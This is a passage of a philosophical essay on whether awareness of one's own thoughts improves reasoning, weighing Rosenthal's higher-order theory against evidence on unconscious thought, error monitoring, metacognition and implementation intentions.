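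The shopping studies are even further from testing awareness. The researchers concede that asking people cannot reveal whether they are thinking unconsciously, so they counted people who reported little conscious thought about the product as unconscious thinkers. But someone who bought a sofa after little thought may have already known what they wanted. Dissatisfied customers may also have agonised because none of the sofas was quite right.

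The people solving anagrams may not have been thinking about cars at all. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe two experiments that bear on this worry. In one, participants chose a roommate better after seven minutes of distraction than after two, as one would expect if they kept thinking about the choice unconsciously. In the other, participants read 18 statements about a man called Jeroen, some suggesting intelligence, some idealism and some extraversion. After a distraction, they recalled the statements grouped by trait, but only if they had known that questions about Jeroen were coming. A mere rest should have helped equally whether or not they expected questions. But those who expected them also had a reason to think about Jeroen consciously between parts of the distracting task.

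### Repeating the experiment with more people

The claim that people choose better after distraction than after deliberation became known as the unconscious thought advantage, and many laboratories tested it. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, counted 55 published experiments on the quality of judgments and choices. Distraction led to better results in 25, deliberation in four, and the other 26 showed no significant difference. The early experiment on choosing a flat also looked less impressive. The difference between distracted people and those who chose at once had reached significance only on a one-tailed test, which Nieuwenstein and van Rijn reject, and the difference between 59 and 47 percent was even smaller.

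Supporters of the theory thought that the effect was real but depended on the details. In 2011, Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues published a meta-analysis of published and unpublished data and found a pooled effect of 0.218 standard deviations in favour of distraction, which is small by the usual conventions. The effect was larger when the choice was complex, when participants tried to form an overall impression, when pictures accompanied the facts and when the distracting task was a word-search puzzle. It would be odd if the merits of unconscious thought depended on the kind of puzzle, but critics could now test the effect under the conditions that the analysis had found favourable.

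Nieuwenstein and van Rijn followed it in an experiment with 48 students and found no significant advantage. In three further experiments they tested tired participants and harder choices, and the only significant difference favoured deliberation, when the choice was more complex. They also noticed that in all but one of the earlier studies that had found the advantage, the people who deliberated had done no better than chance.

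Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then repeated the first of these experiments with 399 students. Each student chose once among four cars and once among four flats. Every option had twelve properties, of which nine were desirable in the best option, six in the middling ones and three in the worst. Students deliberated before one choice and did a word-search puzzle for three minutes before the other. If the effect had been as large as Strick and colleagues estimated, an experiment of this size would have had a more than 99 percent chance of detecting it.

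The students chose the best option 58.2 percent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 percent of the time after the puzzle, not a significant difference. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also tested whether the data better fitted no effect or an effect of the size that the theory's proponents had been reporting. Using only each student's first choice, they found that the data favoured no effect by a factor of 7.83. They acknowledge that the factor would be lower against a hypothesis that predicted a smaller effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large advantage for distraction, but weaker evidence against a tiny one.

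To work out what the proponents would predict, they had pooled six of the proponents' experiments. In those, 62 percent of the distracted participants chose correctly, compared with only 31 percent of the deliberators. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. The distracted participants did equally well in the large replication, so nearly all of the difference between the results comes from the deliberators. The comparison is loose because the materials differed somewhat between experiments, but it suggests that the original finding needs an explanation of why a few dozen people deliberated so badly, rather than of any special ability of unconscious thought.

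Chance is a plausible explanation for the positive results, because each participant typically made a single choice and the groups were small. In a meta-analysis of 61 results, Nieuwenstein and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15, but the significant results in favour of distraction came only from the less precise studies. This pattern could have arisen if researchers or journals left small studies with contrary results unpublished. After a standard correction, which fills in missing studies on the assumption that results should scatter evenly around the true average, the effect fell to 0.018 (with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.14). The number of papers on the theory slowly declined after 2011, though Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that citations of the theory kept rising.

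*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) pools the studies in which doctors, medical students and clinical psychology students judged cases after distraction. It finds no reliable advantage from distraction. The average effect was 0.14, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.43, which is wide enough to allow a useful benefit or a modest harm. Distraction seemed to make experts slightly worse and novices slightly better, though neither effect was clearly different from zero. The theory's supporters had suggested the reverse, and experts might be expected to benefit more because they know what matters in a case and could perhaps weigh it without effort.

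The failed replications may be weak evidence for Rosenthal, even though it would be enough for him if people chose just as well after a puzzle as after deliberation, since awareness of deliberating would then seem to add nothing. Students in the large replication who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and the median in one of the medical studies was seven seconds. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while reading about the options, then either remember their opinion or look for reasons to keep it. If so, both groups did most of their deciding while they were attending to the facts and probably aware of their reactions to them. Comparing the groups would then reveal very little about how well anyone thinks without awareness.

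### Sums, phrases and inferences from things nobody sees

Another group of experiments removes awareness more thoroughly by hiding the material. In 2012 Sklar and colleagues reported that people can read short phrases and do arithmetic without being aware of the words or numbers. They showed the material to one eye while flashing bright patterns at the other, a method called continuous flash suppression. *Definitely maybe* explains that other ways of hiding a stimulus either work only when it is shown very briefly or make it hard to control how long it stays hidden.

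In one of their experiments, the hidden material was an expression such as "9 − 3 − 4 =". Participants then read a visible number aloud. If they had unconsciously worked out the answer, they should have been quicker to say "two" than "three". On average, they said the correct answer about 11 milliseconds faster than a wrong one after subtractions, but not after additions.

Shanks reanalysed the data. Sklar and colleagues had checked for awareness by showing participants the same expressions again and asking whether the first digit was odd or even. Guessing would have given 50 percent correct, but the 42 participants averaged 65 percent and 34 of them scored above 50, so most of them could apparently see something. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people who seemed to have been aware of the expressions, and the remaining 17 still responded faster to correct answers.

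Shanks argues that this procedure would have produced such a result even if nobody had done any unconscious arithmetic. A score on an awareness test depends partly on luck. If you pick out the people with low scores, you get some who saw nothing and others who saw something but guessed badly. As a group, they were more aware than their scores suggest. Their reading speeds come from a different test, on which they had no particular reason to be unlucky, so their results there will tend to be closer to the average for all participants. The average participant, who could often see the digits, was faster with correct answers.

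The size of this effect depends on how closely the two scores go together. Here the correlation was only 0.198. The 17 participants scored 0.785 standard deviations below the average for awareness, so one would expect their advantage for correct answers to be below average by just

0.198 × 0.785 ≈ 0.155 standard deviations.

That would still leave it above zero. Their actual advantage was slightly higher than average, but with so few people the margin of error just about includes the predicted value. The data are therefore consistent with there being no unconscious arithmetic, though they don't rule it out. Researchers could avoid the problem by testing awareness twice, using the first test to choose the participants and the second to estimate their awareness.

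Incoherent phrases broke through the flashing patterns sooner than coherent ones, as though people had understood the words before seeing them. *The ethical relevance of the unconscious* cites this as proof that the brain can process the meaning of several words outside awareness. But in 2018 Rabagliati, Robertson and Carmel tried to replicate and extend the finding in ten experiments, and found no sign that people understood hidden words or phrases. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe an older experiment that also suggests a limit, because the hidden words "not good" influenced people the way "good" would.

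The evidence is stronger for simpler kinds of unconscious processing. In experiments by Dehaene and colleagues, people judged whether a visible number was larger or smaller than five, and were faster when a hidden number was on the same side of five. According to *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers*, many studies have found that people can register what a hidden number means. The paper distinguishes this from integration, which means combining two or more hidden items into something new, such as a sum. Reasoning needs integration, for which the results are less settled. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, call the findings from continuous flash suppression "strikingly heterogeneous".

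Reverberi and colleagues tried to test logical inference more directly in experiments published in 2012. Participants read a conditional premise in plain view, and then a second premise appeared too briefly for them to notice. They then had to say whether a number was odd or even. They answered faster when the number followed from the two premises by *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). There was no such effect for the disjunctive syllogism (P or Q; not P; therefore Q). It is not clear that the *modus ponens* effect involved inference. Someone who has just read that if there is a 3 there is an 8 may think of 8 when a hidden 3 appears because the sentence has linked the two numbers, much as having fun makes Boghossian's depressive think of suffering.

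If all these claims were true, people could take one or two short reasoning steps with material they can't see. That would refute the view that reasoning *requires* consciousness, but it wouldn't show whether awareness improves ordinary planning. Rosenthal's position would not be seriously damaged if all the claims were false, because the unconscious thoughts he describes are often about things people have seen and heard clearly.

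### Answers that arrive during a break

Incubation, in which a solution comes to someone after they put the problem aside, avoids the difficulty with hidden material. The cook in the earlier example had spent an hour on the problem and knew it thoroughly. Artists and Nobel laureates have reported many similar experiences. Their reports are good evidence that solutions sometimes come to people this way, but much weaker evidence about what happened beforehand, since the person is assumed to have been unaware of it.

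Dijksterhuis and Nordgren report that psychologists at first had trouble producing the effect in the laboratory. Later experiments found that people who took a break from a puzzle were more likely to solve it than people who did not, but the researchers generally explained this by a change of approach. A chess player stuck on a bad idea may forget it after a distraction and start again with a better one. On that account, no thinking about the problem needs to happen during the break.

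Both explanations predict that a break helps, but they differ on when the progress occurs. If unconscious work goes on during the break, some people should come back with the answer, or at least closer to it. If the break only clears away a bad idea, they should come back no closer, but then make faster progress. An answer that arrives while someone is chopping onions may not be the result of unconscious work, because the person could have consciously returned to the problem for a second or two, with the bad idea gone, and afterwards remembered only the answer. Interrupting people at random during the break to ask what was on their minds would help show whether this happens, although frequent interruptions might remind them of the problem.

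Even a clear case of unconscious work would not show what awareness adds. The people in these experiments first work on the problem consciously, and nobody knows how they would have done if they had worked on it unconsciously from the start. A break may also help because it stops people from concentrating on the wrong thing. In that case, misdirected attention would have held them back, and their awareness of their thoughts might have been harmless.

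### Thirteen times fourteen

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren themselves believe that unconscious thought cannot follow rules, though it can conform to them, as a falling apple conforms to the law of gravity. If someone asks you for 13 × 14 and you spend two weeks in Tuscany without consciously working on it, you will not come back with the answer. They think unconscious thought gives rough estimates instead. In one study they cite, participants watched advertisements while 75 pieces of information about the changing values of five shares went by on the same screen. Afterwards they could not state the average returns, but they had a feeling for which shares had done best. By the same reasoning, someone with a strict rent limit of €600 has to think consciously to treat a flat at €605 differently from one at €595.

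Rosenthal accepts that people do sums more efficiently when they do them consciously, and says that awareness might seem to have a function at least here. He presents this greater efficiency as a finding of Dijksterhuis and colleagues, but their four experiments contain no arithmetic. They say, as background to their hypothesis, that arithmetic needs conscious *attention*. This is probably right, since it is hard to multiply two-digit numbers while talking about something else. But it doesn't show that people must also be aware of their thoughts about the numbers.

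Rosenthal attributes the apparent exception to verbalising. Children learn the rules of arithmetic by saying them, so people apply the rules best when they put them into words, silently or aloud. He also holds that in humans, a thought expressed in words is always conscious. On his account, verbalising therefore causes both the efficiency and the awareness, and the awareness contributes nothing to the efficiency.

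Rosenthal bases the last step of this argument on the claim that saying "it's raining" does much the same job in conversation as saying "I think it's raining". Anyone who says the first could as easily have said the second, which expresses a higher-order thought, so he concludes that the speaker must have had that thought. But if I could easily have said something, it only follows that I was in a position to have the thought, not that I had it. Rosenthal insists on this distinction elsewhere, when he rejects Carruthers's view that a mere disposition to have a higher-order thought is enough to make a state conscious. His claim may still be true, since people who talk their way through a sum do seem to know what they are thinking, but it needs better support.

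If he is right that verbalising always brings awareness with it, the effects of the two will be hard to separate. One could keep people from talking to themselves, perhaps by making them repeat a nonsense syllable, and see how well they calculate. If they did badly while remaining aware of every step they attempted, that would suggest awareness without words is not enough. Conversely, if someone who calculates by picturing beads on an abacus were fast, accurate and aware of each step, words could not be what made her efficient, although the picturing might be.

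If verbalising explains why people do arithmetic well when they think consciously, as Rosenthal suggests, it may also explain why they sometimes choose badly. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren say that conscious thinkers give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words. They describe an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with it weeks later than people who just chose. The first group had to write their reasons down, and the reasons they gave may not have been their real ones. So even if the unconscious thought advantage had held up, it might have shown only that people choose cars badly when they talk themselves through the choice. Rosenthal needs evidence that separates verbalising from awareness before he can attribute the successes of conscious thinking to verbalising and its failures to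 awareness.

### If unconscious thought is possible but no better

Rosenthal's argument from content and his everyday examples don't depend on the unconscious thought advantage. People do sometimes arrive at sensible plans without being aware of having made them, and the failed replications give no reason to doubt it. But without the advantage, he loses his best experimental answer to the objection that awareness, like the pencil, might help without being necessary. If people had regularly done worse with awareness on hard problems, he could have replied that awareness doesn't help with them. If unconscious thinking merely works, his opponent can accept every example of it and say that the person would have done better still with awareness.

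He also loses his experimental reason for thinking that awareness matters least in long and complicated reasoning, where even a small improvement at each step would make the greatest difference, as the arithmetic of the ten-step argument showed. But his opponents have gained no evidence that awareness improves reasoning. People were no better at choosing a flat after several minutes set aside for deliberation than after several minutes of looking for hidden words. If awareness of one's thinking helps, the benefit is more likely to appear in tasks where people have to catch a mistake in their own working than in choices they have settled within half a minute.

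## Whether awareness is needed to monitor and correct reasoning

People who catch a mistake in their own reasoning seem to be thinking about their thinking. If they are, awareness of one's thoughts is useful for catching mistakes, even if it adds nothing to reasoning that is going well. Several writers go further and argue that people could not control or correct their thinking without this awareness.

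### Knowing what to do next

Armstrong compared thinking to bodily action. To pick up a cup, you have to see or feel how far your hand has got, or you won't know when to close your fingers. Armstrong thought that someone doing long division in their head needs the same kind of feedback. In a passage that Seli quotes, Armstrong says that the intention to do the sum keeps the person working. At each stage they learn by introspection what they have reached, and they choose the next step accordingly. The intention stops operating when they recognise that they have the answer. Armstrong concluded that a mind can work towards a purpose only if the person is aware of what is going on in it.

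Rosenthal replies that the comparison with perception is misleading. People seldom if ever handle their thoughts as they handle the objects they see, because each thought tends to cause the next directly. This direct causation explains how a calculation proceeds from one step to the next, but not how the person knows it is finished.

Seli has a better answer, which is that the feedback can be what the person has just thought, without any further thought about having thought it. To divide 952 by 7, you begin by noting that 7 goes into 9 once, with 2 left over. That fact about numbers leads you to divide 25 by 7 next. Stopping works in much the same way. Suppose you are trying to remember the colour of the dress Jane wore to a party, and you think of red. You can stop if you judge that the dress was red and that "red" is the name of a colour, which is the kind of answer you wanted, and neither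 judgment is about you.

This doesn't cover someone who loses their place. If the phone rings in the middle of the division, you may wonder whether you have already dealt with the 5. That is a question about what you have done, but it concerns a step you took before the phone rang. Remembering the step would not make it conscious, since on Rosenthal's theory the step and the thought about it would have to occur together. Armstrong's division example shows that people need to keep track of their results, and sometimes of their past steps, but not that they need to be aware of each thought as they have it.

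### Whether beliefs can correct themselves

According to Rosenthal, Sydney Shoemaker argues that a change of mind is rational in the same way an action is. If you want bread and believe the baker is open, your belief and desire together represent walking to the baker as sensible, and that makes the walk rational. Similarly, a change in your beliefs is rational only if something represents that change as sensible. Shoemaker claims that beliefs about bakers can't do this because they don't represent changes in themselves, so you would need beliefs about your beliefs, along with a desire that they be consistent.

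Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, discusses a further reason Shoemaker gives for thinking that correcting your reasoning requires awareness of your beliefs. The sentences "the baker is open today" and "the baker is closed today" contradict each other, but this is a problem only when one person believes both. So it may seem that you can't see the problem unless you know that you believe both.

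Fricke argues that Shoemaker is mistaken, and the case for this is fairly simple. If you believe that the baker is open and then see a "closed" sign on the door, the sign gives you a reason to think that the baker is not open. It does so without your also having to think that your beliefs have become inconsistent or want to make them consistent. The comparison with action fails here because walking to the shop requires a desire that the walk would satisfy, whereas giving up a belief may require only evidence that it is false.

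A defender of Shoemaker can point to what people do when the evidence conflicts. If a bakery has a "closed" sign up but its lights are on, you might try the door. This action seems to make sense only because you don't know whether the bakery is open. But being in doubt about the bakery is different from believing that you are in doubt. The doubt and the wish for bread are enough to explain why you try the door.

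Even if Shoemaker were right, awareness of the kind Rosenthal has in mind would not immediately follow. Shoemaker says that second-order beliefs give people knowledge of their first-order beliefs, not that they make those beliefs conscious. A person can know about a belief that is not conscious, just as a patient can learn of an unconscious desire from a psychiatrist.

### A travel plan with one false step

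The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2020) argues in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* that when a plan with several steps fails, people face the credit assignment problem of working out which step to blame. This hardly matters for habits, which people can improve gradually by trial and error, but a plan they will use only once gives them no such opportunity. If each of five steps could stay as it is or change in three ways, there would be 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, versions of the plan to try. Rolls proposes that people avoid trying them all by having thoughts about the steps, finding the weak one and changing it. He thinks this is why the capacity for such thoughts evolved.

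Suppose Ben wants to take his mother to a concert by the sea on Sunday evening. He reasons as follows:

1. The 4:40 bus will get us to the station by 5:00.
2. We can catch the 5:10 train.
3. The train will get us to the coast by 6:20.
4. The hotel is a 20-minute walk from there, so we can leave our bags by 6:45.
5. The hall is next door, so we will be in our seats by 7:30.

The second step is false, because the 5:10 runs only from Monday to Friday.

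On Saturday, Ben remembers his sister complaining that there are no trains to the coast on Sunday afternoons. This conflicts only with the second step. Ben stops believing that they can catch the 5:10 and asks a neighbour if he can borrow her car. He does not need to think about his own beliefs to do this. The case fits Rosenthal's reply to an earlier version of Rolls's argument, which is that a mistaken step will probably clash with something else the person believes, and that the clash will show where the mistake is.

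Now suppose the sister never complained, but a friend who lives near the hall tells Ben that he won't get there by 7:30 if he leaves at 4:40. Ben trusts the friend, so he can conclude that at least one of his five steps is wrong. But the friend's remark conflicts with his conclusion and not with any particular step. Ben still has to revise his plan, but he can't tell from the remark what to revise.

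Rosenthal says that when beliefs compete, the winners are those with stronger causal ties to the person's other states. Ben would then give up whichever step he holds most weakly. This is often a good policy, since people are more often wrong about things they are unsure of. But this policy would mislead Ben. He takes the 5:10 home from work every weekday and has walked to the hotel only once, so he is surer of the train than of anything else in the plan.

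Suppose he would have put the chance of being wrong at 2 percent for the train, 20 percent for the walk and 5 percent for each of the other steps. If the steps are independent and exactly one is false, the probability that a given step is the false one is proportional to its odds of being false,

p / (1 − p).

The walk then has a 58 percent chance of being the mistake, and the train less than 5 percent, so Ben will check a map of the seafront before a timetable.

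If he thinks about the steps themselves, he may do better. He asks himself why he is so sure of the train, and realises that he has only ever caught it on weekdays. If he now thinks there is an even chance that it doesn't run on Sundays, the probability that his mistake is about the train rises to 71 percent, and the probability that it is about the walk falls to 18 percent. This kind of case best supports Rolls's view, because a simple competition between beliefs would have kept the false one.

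But Ben benefited from finding out what his confidence rested on, not from being aware of his belief about the train. He could express what he found out without mentioning himself, by saying that a train running on Fridays is weak evidence that it runs on Sundays. A higher-order thought about his belief would be "I think we can catch the 5:10." He could have a thought like that about each of the five steps and still not know which to doubt.

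Rolls's own example has the same feature. Someone plans on the assumption that if A does X, B will probably do Y, and then C will be able to do Z. When it turns out that C cannot do Z, the planner guesses that B did not do Y, which is a guess about B. Seli makes the same objection to Rolls in general terms, saying that people can correct a false step by thinking that it is false, without thinking that they believe it.

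Ben's mind could locate such mistakes by keeping a record of what depends on what. It would link their arrival at the coast to the train, and the train to his experience of weekdays. When the friend casts doubt on the conclusion, the doubt could spread back along these links until it reached a poorly supported step. Computer programs called truth maintenance systems have kept such records since the 1970s, storing each conclusion with its assumptions so that they can trace a contradiction back to its possible sources. Rolls compares the problem of the failed plan to training an artificial neural network, in which an error at the output has to be traced back through earlier layers to individual connections. He would say that this kind of learning is slow, while Ben's plan is for one Sunday, but a record of dependencies can be made for a single plan.

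With such a record, Rosenthal could explain how Ben finds the mistake even when the conflict alone does not reveal it. It is less certain that people keep such records, since they often forget where they learned something. If Ben has forgotten why he believes in the 5:10, he won't remember just by being aware of the belief. That awareness might prompt him to search his memory, which would help, but the friend's remark might prompt the same search.

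### Monitoring that leaves out the thinker

Rolls could answer that a system that tracks the links between Ben's thoughts already has higher-order thoughts. Rosenthal would disagree, because of what he says about executive function, the ability to adjust one's behaviour and the intentions behind it. Ben uses this ability when he gives up on the train but keeps the aim of getting to the concert. Rosenthal allows that executive function may sometimes involve states about other mental states, but denies that these must be the kind that make a thought conscious.

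Unlike a higher-order thought, a monitoring state might register only that a thought with one content conflicts with the others, and that a thought with a different content would not. It could single out the thought that the 5:10 runs on Sunday without representing that *Ben* has that thought. A monitor with access to only one mind does not need to represent whose thoughts it is monitoring, just as a smoke alarm connected to only one house does not need to represent whose house it is in.

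The reply still depends on Rosenthal's account of awareness. On Armstrong's inner-sense account, anything in Ben's mind that detects his current thoughts could count as awareness, whether or not it represents Ben.

Research on metacognition gives him some independent support. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, separate three questions that are easy to confuse. They ask whether a behaviour depends on the person's other behaviour, as a rating of confidence in one's last answer does, whether it involves representing a mental state, and whether the person can report what is going on. Suppose someone has to say whether a faint light appeared, and then how confident they are. Their rating is about their answer, but they may base it entirely on how strong the signal was, without representing their decision.

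Some experiments measure how long an animal will wait for a reward after making a choice. An animal that waits longer when it is more likely to have chosen correctly is in some sense monitoring its performance, though it reports nothing. Fleming and colleagues do not rule out that such monitoring sometimes involves representing mental states. In some patients, brain damage makes confidence judgments less accurate without impairing performance on the task itself, which suggests that the two rely on at least partly separate processes. But Fleming and colleagues point out that a separate process need not represent one's own mind, and they treat each case as an open empirical question.

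When a name is on the tip of your tongue, you are monitoring your memory successfully even though the memory itself is not conscious. You may feel sure that you know Elton John's real name, for example, but be unable to produce it. According to Fleming and colleagues, Rosenthal has used such cases to argue that metacognition and higher-order thoughts have little in common. But these cases don't show that awareness has no part in monitoring, because the *feeling* of knowing is conscious and may be what keeps you trying to remember.

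### Mistakes that people correct without noticing

If people can correct errors they are unaware of making, correction does not always require awareness. Fleming and colleagues say that people do sometimes adjust their behaviour after an error they don't report. They cite an experiment on skilled typists that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published in 2010. The typists copied words while a computer corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. When asked about their performance, the typists generally took credit for the corrected words and accepted blame for the inserted errors. But their typing slowed down only after errors they had actually made.

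So something in the typists detected their real errors even when they said they had made none. Some may have briefly noticed an error and then changed their minds after seeing the screen, in which case they were not entirely unaware of it. Still, the slowing did not depend on what they finally believed about their performance.

Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues got a different result in 2001 with a task in which people have to look *away* from something that suddenly appears. People often glance towards it first without realising it. They almost always corrected these unnoticed glances immediately, and faster than the ones they noticed, which also tended to be larger. An early electrical brain response that typically follows errors occurred whether or not they noticed the error, but a later response was much stronger when they did. Unlike the typists, they did not slow down on the trial after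 an error they had missed.

Both experiments show that people can detect and correct a slip without being able to report it. In the eye-movement experiment, awareness may also have helped people be more careful afterwards, although larger errors might have caused both the awareness and the caution. Neither experiment tested reasoning. A typist who means to type "house" can compare each keystroke with the word, and someone who is supposed to look left can compare the movement with the instruction. Ben has nothing like this to compare his plan with, because he doesn't know in advance when he can get to the concert. Rosenthal's opponents can therefore accept the results and argue that mistakes in reasoning are harder to detect.

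### Deciding whether to go on thinking

Seli agrees with Rosenthal about inference, but thinks that awareness helps people decide whether to continue a line of thought, as the student with four problems left has to do. To explain why, Seli distinguishes reacting to a thought by habit from reacting by reasoning. Suppose someone with intrusive thoughts learns to snap a rubber band on their wrist whenever they occur. With enough practice, the thoughts may trigger the movement directly. A beginner has to reason, perhaps very quickly, that the thoughts have come back and that snapping the band should distract them. This reasoning starts from the premise that certain thoughts are occurring now, and anyone who accepts this premise is aware of the thoughts.

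People make similar judgments about ordinary thinking. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may think it begins with T, feel that this is promising and keep going. Someone who has made no progress in a quarter of an hour may try another approach or leave the problem for later. *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* uses such judgments to explain why people are usually conscious of difficult thinking. Difficult thinking is more likely to go badly, so assessing it is more useful. On this view, awareness accompanies hard reasoning without improving any of its steps.

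The most serious difficulty for Seli comes from Rosenthal's point about monitors that leave out the thinker. Someone who puts down a crossword because they think "this crossword is too hard" is having a thought about the crossword. Its truth depends on the person's abilities, but so does the truth of "this suitcase is too heavy", and nobody has to think about their own mind to put down a suitcase. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (2024) lists cues that people are thought to use in monitoring their reasoning, including how easily the thinking goes, how complex the task looks and how long a response takes. According to *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026), such monitoring assesses how likely a mental effort is to succeed, and so affects whether people begin it or give up. A person could respond to these cues without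 thinking about their own thoughts.

Seli says that in these cases people consider their own efforts as well as the problem. That is surely true some of the time, but a simple rule may be enough. A student can decide beforehand to spend ten minutes on each question and then move on, using a clock rather than self-awareness. Fleming and colleagues describe an argument by Fletcher and Carruthers that people often manage their reasoning with strategies they have learned for themselves or from their culture. But Fletcher and Carruthers add that people also monitor their own minds with the capacity they use to understand other minds.

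Seli's case is stronger when a person is thinking about the wrong thing. A man reading a contract may start wondering what to have for dinner. He can't learn from the thought of dinner that he ought to be reading the contract, and the contract may be too easy for any difficulty to alert him. If he catches himself and reasons that dinner can wait, he seems to need the thought that he is thinking about dinner. He could instead notice that he hasn't turned a page for five minutes and infer that his mind has wandered, but that would be slower. Here awareness provides information that is hard to get as quickly in any other way.

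A further objection to Seli is that judging how well the last ten minutes have gone mainly requires a person to consider thoughts they have already had, and thinking about those thoughts now does not make them conscious. Seli answers that the person's latest thought matters most, since it shows how far they have got. This gives a use for awareness of the latest thought, but not for awareness of all the earlier ones. Awareness would have a larger role if people could remember a thought well enough to assess it only when they had been aware of it at the time, but that claim about memory needs its own evidence.

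Rosenthal also doubts that people often operate on their own thoughts. Seli replies that they may do so regularly without being aware of it, because both a higher-order thought and the reasoning that uses it can be unconscious. This reply is consistent with higher-order theory, but it makes Seli's proposal hard to test, because people who deny assessing their thinking may have done so unconsciously. A better test might be to interrupt people at unpredictable moments and see whether those who knew their minds had wandered return to the task sooner than those who did not. The two groups' distracting thoughts would have to be equally absorbing, because a more absorbing thought may be harder both to notice and to leave.

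### Whether checking makes thinking more accurate

Even if awareness lets people step back and examine their reasoning, they may not reason better as a result. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overrated the benefits of such reflection. They often turn to it because unreflective thinking can go wrong, but reflection is more thinking and can go wrong too. If people needed to check every belief before they could trust it, they would also have to check the results of each check, and they would never finish. Kornblith also worries that reflection often makes people more confident in what they already believed without making them more accurate.

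The regress is a problem only for the view that people *must* reflect before they can trust a belief, since reflection can be useful even if nothing checks it in turn. Kornblith's worry about accuracy is more damaging, because whether a check helps depends on how often it leads people to abandon correct conclusions. Suppose someone reaches the right conclusion 90 percent of the time and then checks each conclusion. If the check corrects half of their mistakes, that alone would raise their accuracy to 95 percent. But if it also leads them to abandon more than about one in 18 of their correct conclusions, their accuracy falls below 90 percent. The more accurate someone's initial conclusions are, the more accurate the check has to be to improve on them.

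Ben's check works because he is right about where his confidence comes from. It would have failed if he had told himself that he must have looked up the Sunday timetable, and then borrowed a map instead of a car. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2025), Josh Weisberg and Rosenthal mention that people monitor their thinking "for error or bias", so Rosenthal does not deny that they try. People are probably better at some kinds of monitoring than others. Someone who checks a sum by doing it again gets the second result from the numbers. But when Anna asks herself why she distrusts the builder, her answer comes from what she believes about her own motives, and a mistaken answer may be as convincing as a correct one.

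## Whether conscious plans and intentions guide action

People can be wrong about their motives and still do what they set out to do. Anna may misunderstand why she distrusts the builder but carry out her plan to hire somebody else. So even if awareness is an unreliable check on thinking, it might help people act on their plans.

Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, argue that conscious plans and intentions guide action. They reject Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which has no effect on the engine. On their view, conscious thought affects action in advance, when people imagine what might happen and decide what they will do about it, but it doesn't directly control the muscles. Someone who decides to walk to the shop is unaware of the processes that control the walking, and performers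 who consciously supervise a practised skill tend to do it worse.

Baumeister and colleagues say that consciousness causes complex behaviour in the same sense that an intention to commit murder causes a murder. The intention doesn't kill anybody by itself, since the murderer also needs a weapon, an opportunity and an unprotected victim. But it is one of the causes if the murder would not have happened in those circumstances without it. This example shows only that the intention is a cause. Awareness of the intention matters only if the same intention would be less likely to lead to murder when the murderer was unaware of it. The researchers don't make this comparison, and they define conscious thoughts partly as thoughts that by default do not function without consciousness, which comes close to assuming their conclusion.

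They also argue that evolution would be unlikely to have favoured anything that uses so much energy unless it brought large benefits. But the energy they describe goes to activity across large parts of the brain, and much of that activity may be needed for the thinking itself, whether or not the thinker is aware of it. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change what people consciously think and then measure what they do.

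### Plans and mental rehearsal

Many of these experiments concern implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if I am in situation Y, I will do Z". Someone who intends to buy milk this week might plan, "if the bus stops at the supermarket, I will get off and buy milk". *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in which such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. If results are normally distributed, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. In most of the studies, the comparison group had also formed an intention to reach the goal, so the plan helped more than the intention alone.

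In *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) analysed 642 tests of planning and found average effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated.

Some estimates are much lower. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* describes three earlier analyses of planning and healty eating, which put the effect at 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, though all three included looser kinds of planning. The last estimate fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias. For children, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an effect of 0.31. This falls to 0.18 without a few small studies that had unusually large effects, but rises to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias. If-then plans probably help,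 but it is uncertain how much.

Mentally rehearsing an action also seems to help. Cole, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, combined 123 comparisons involving 5,685 people and found an average benefit of 0.49. Imagining performing a task well had an effect of 0.67. Imagining the steps towards a goal, which is closest to ordinary planning, had an effect of only 0.17, and with just five comparisons the true value could be zero. Most of the studies don't report clearly whether they assigned people to groups at random. Where random assignment was clear, the effect was 0.61, so careless assignment is unlikely to explain the benefit.

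Other analyses focus on mental practice of physical skills. An older one, summarised in *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*, found an effect of 0.53 standard deviations for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice. In *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020) repeated that analysis with 37 newer studies and, after checking for publication bias, found a correlation of 0.131 between mental practice and performance. This is equivalent to roughly 0.26 standard deviations, half the older figure for mental practice.

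### What these experiments vary

Suppose two people want to buy milk and are aware of what they intend, but only one plans to get off the bus at the supermarket. If that person is more likely to come home with milk, the obvious explanation is that the plan specifies when and where to act. That is a difference in the content of their intentions, so Rosenthal can accept all these results.

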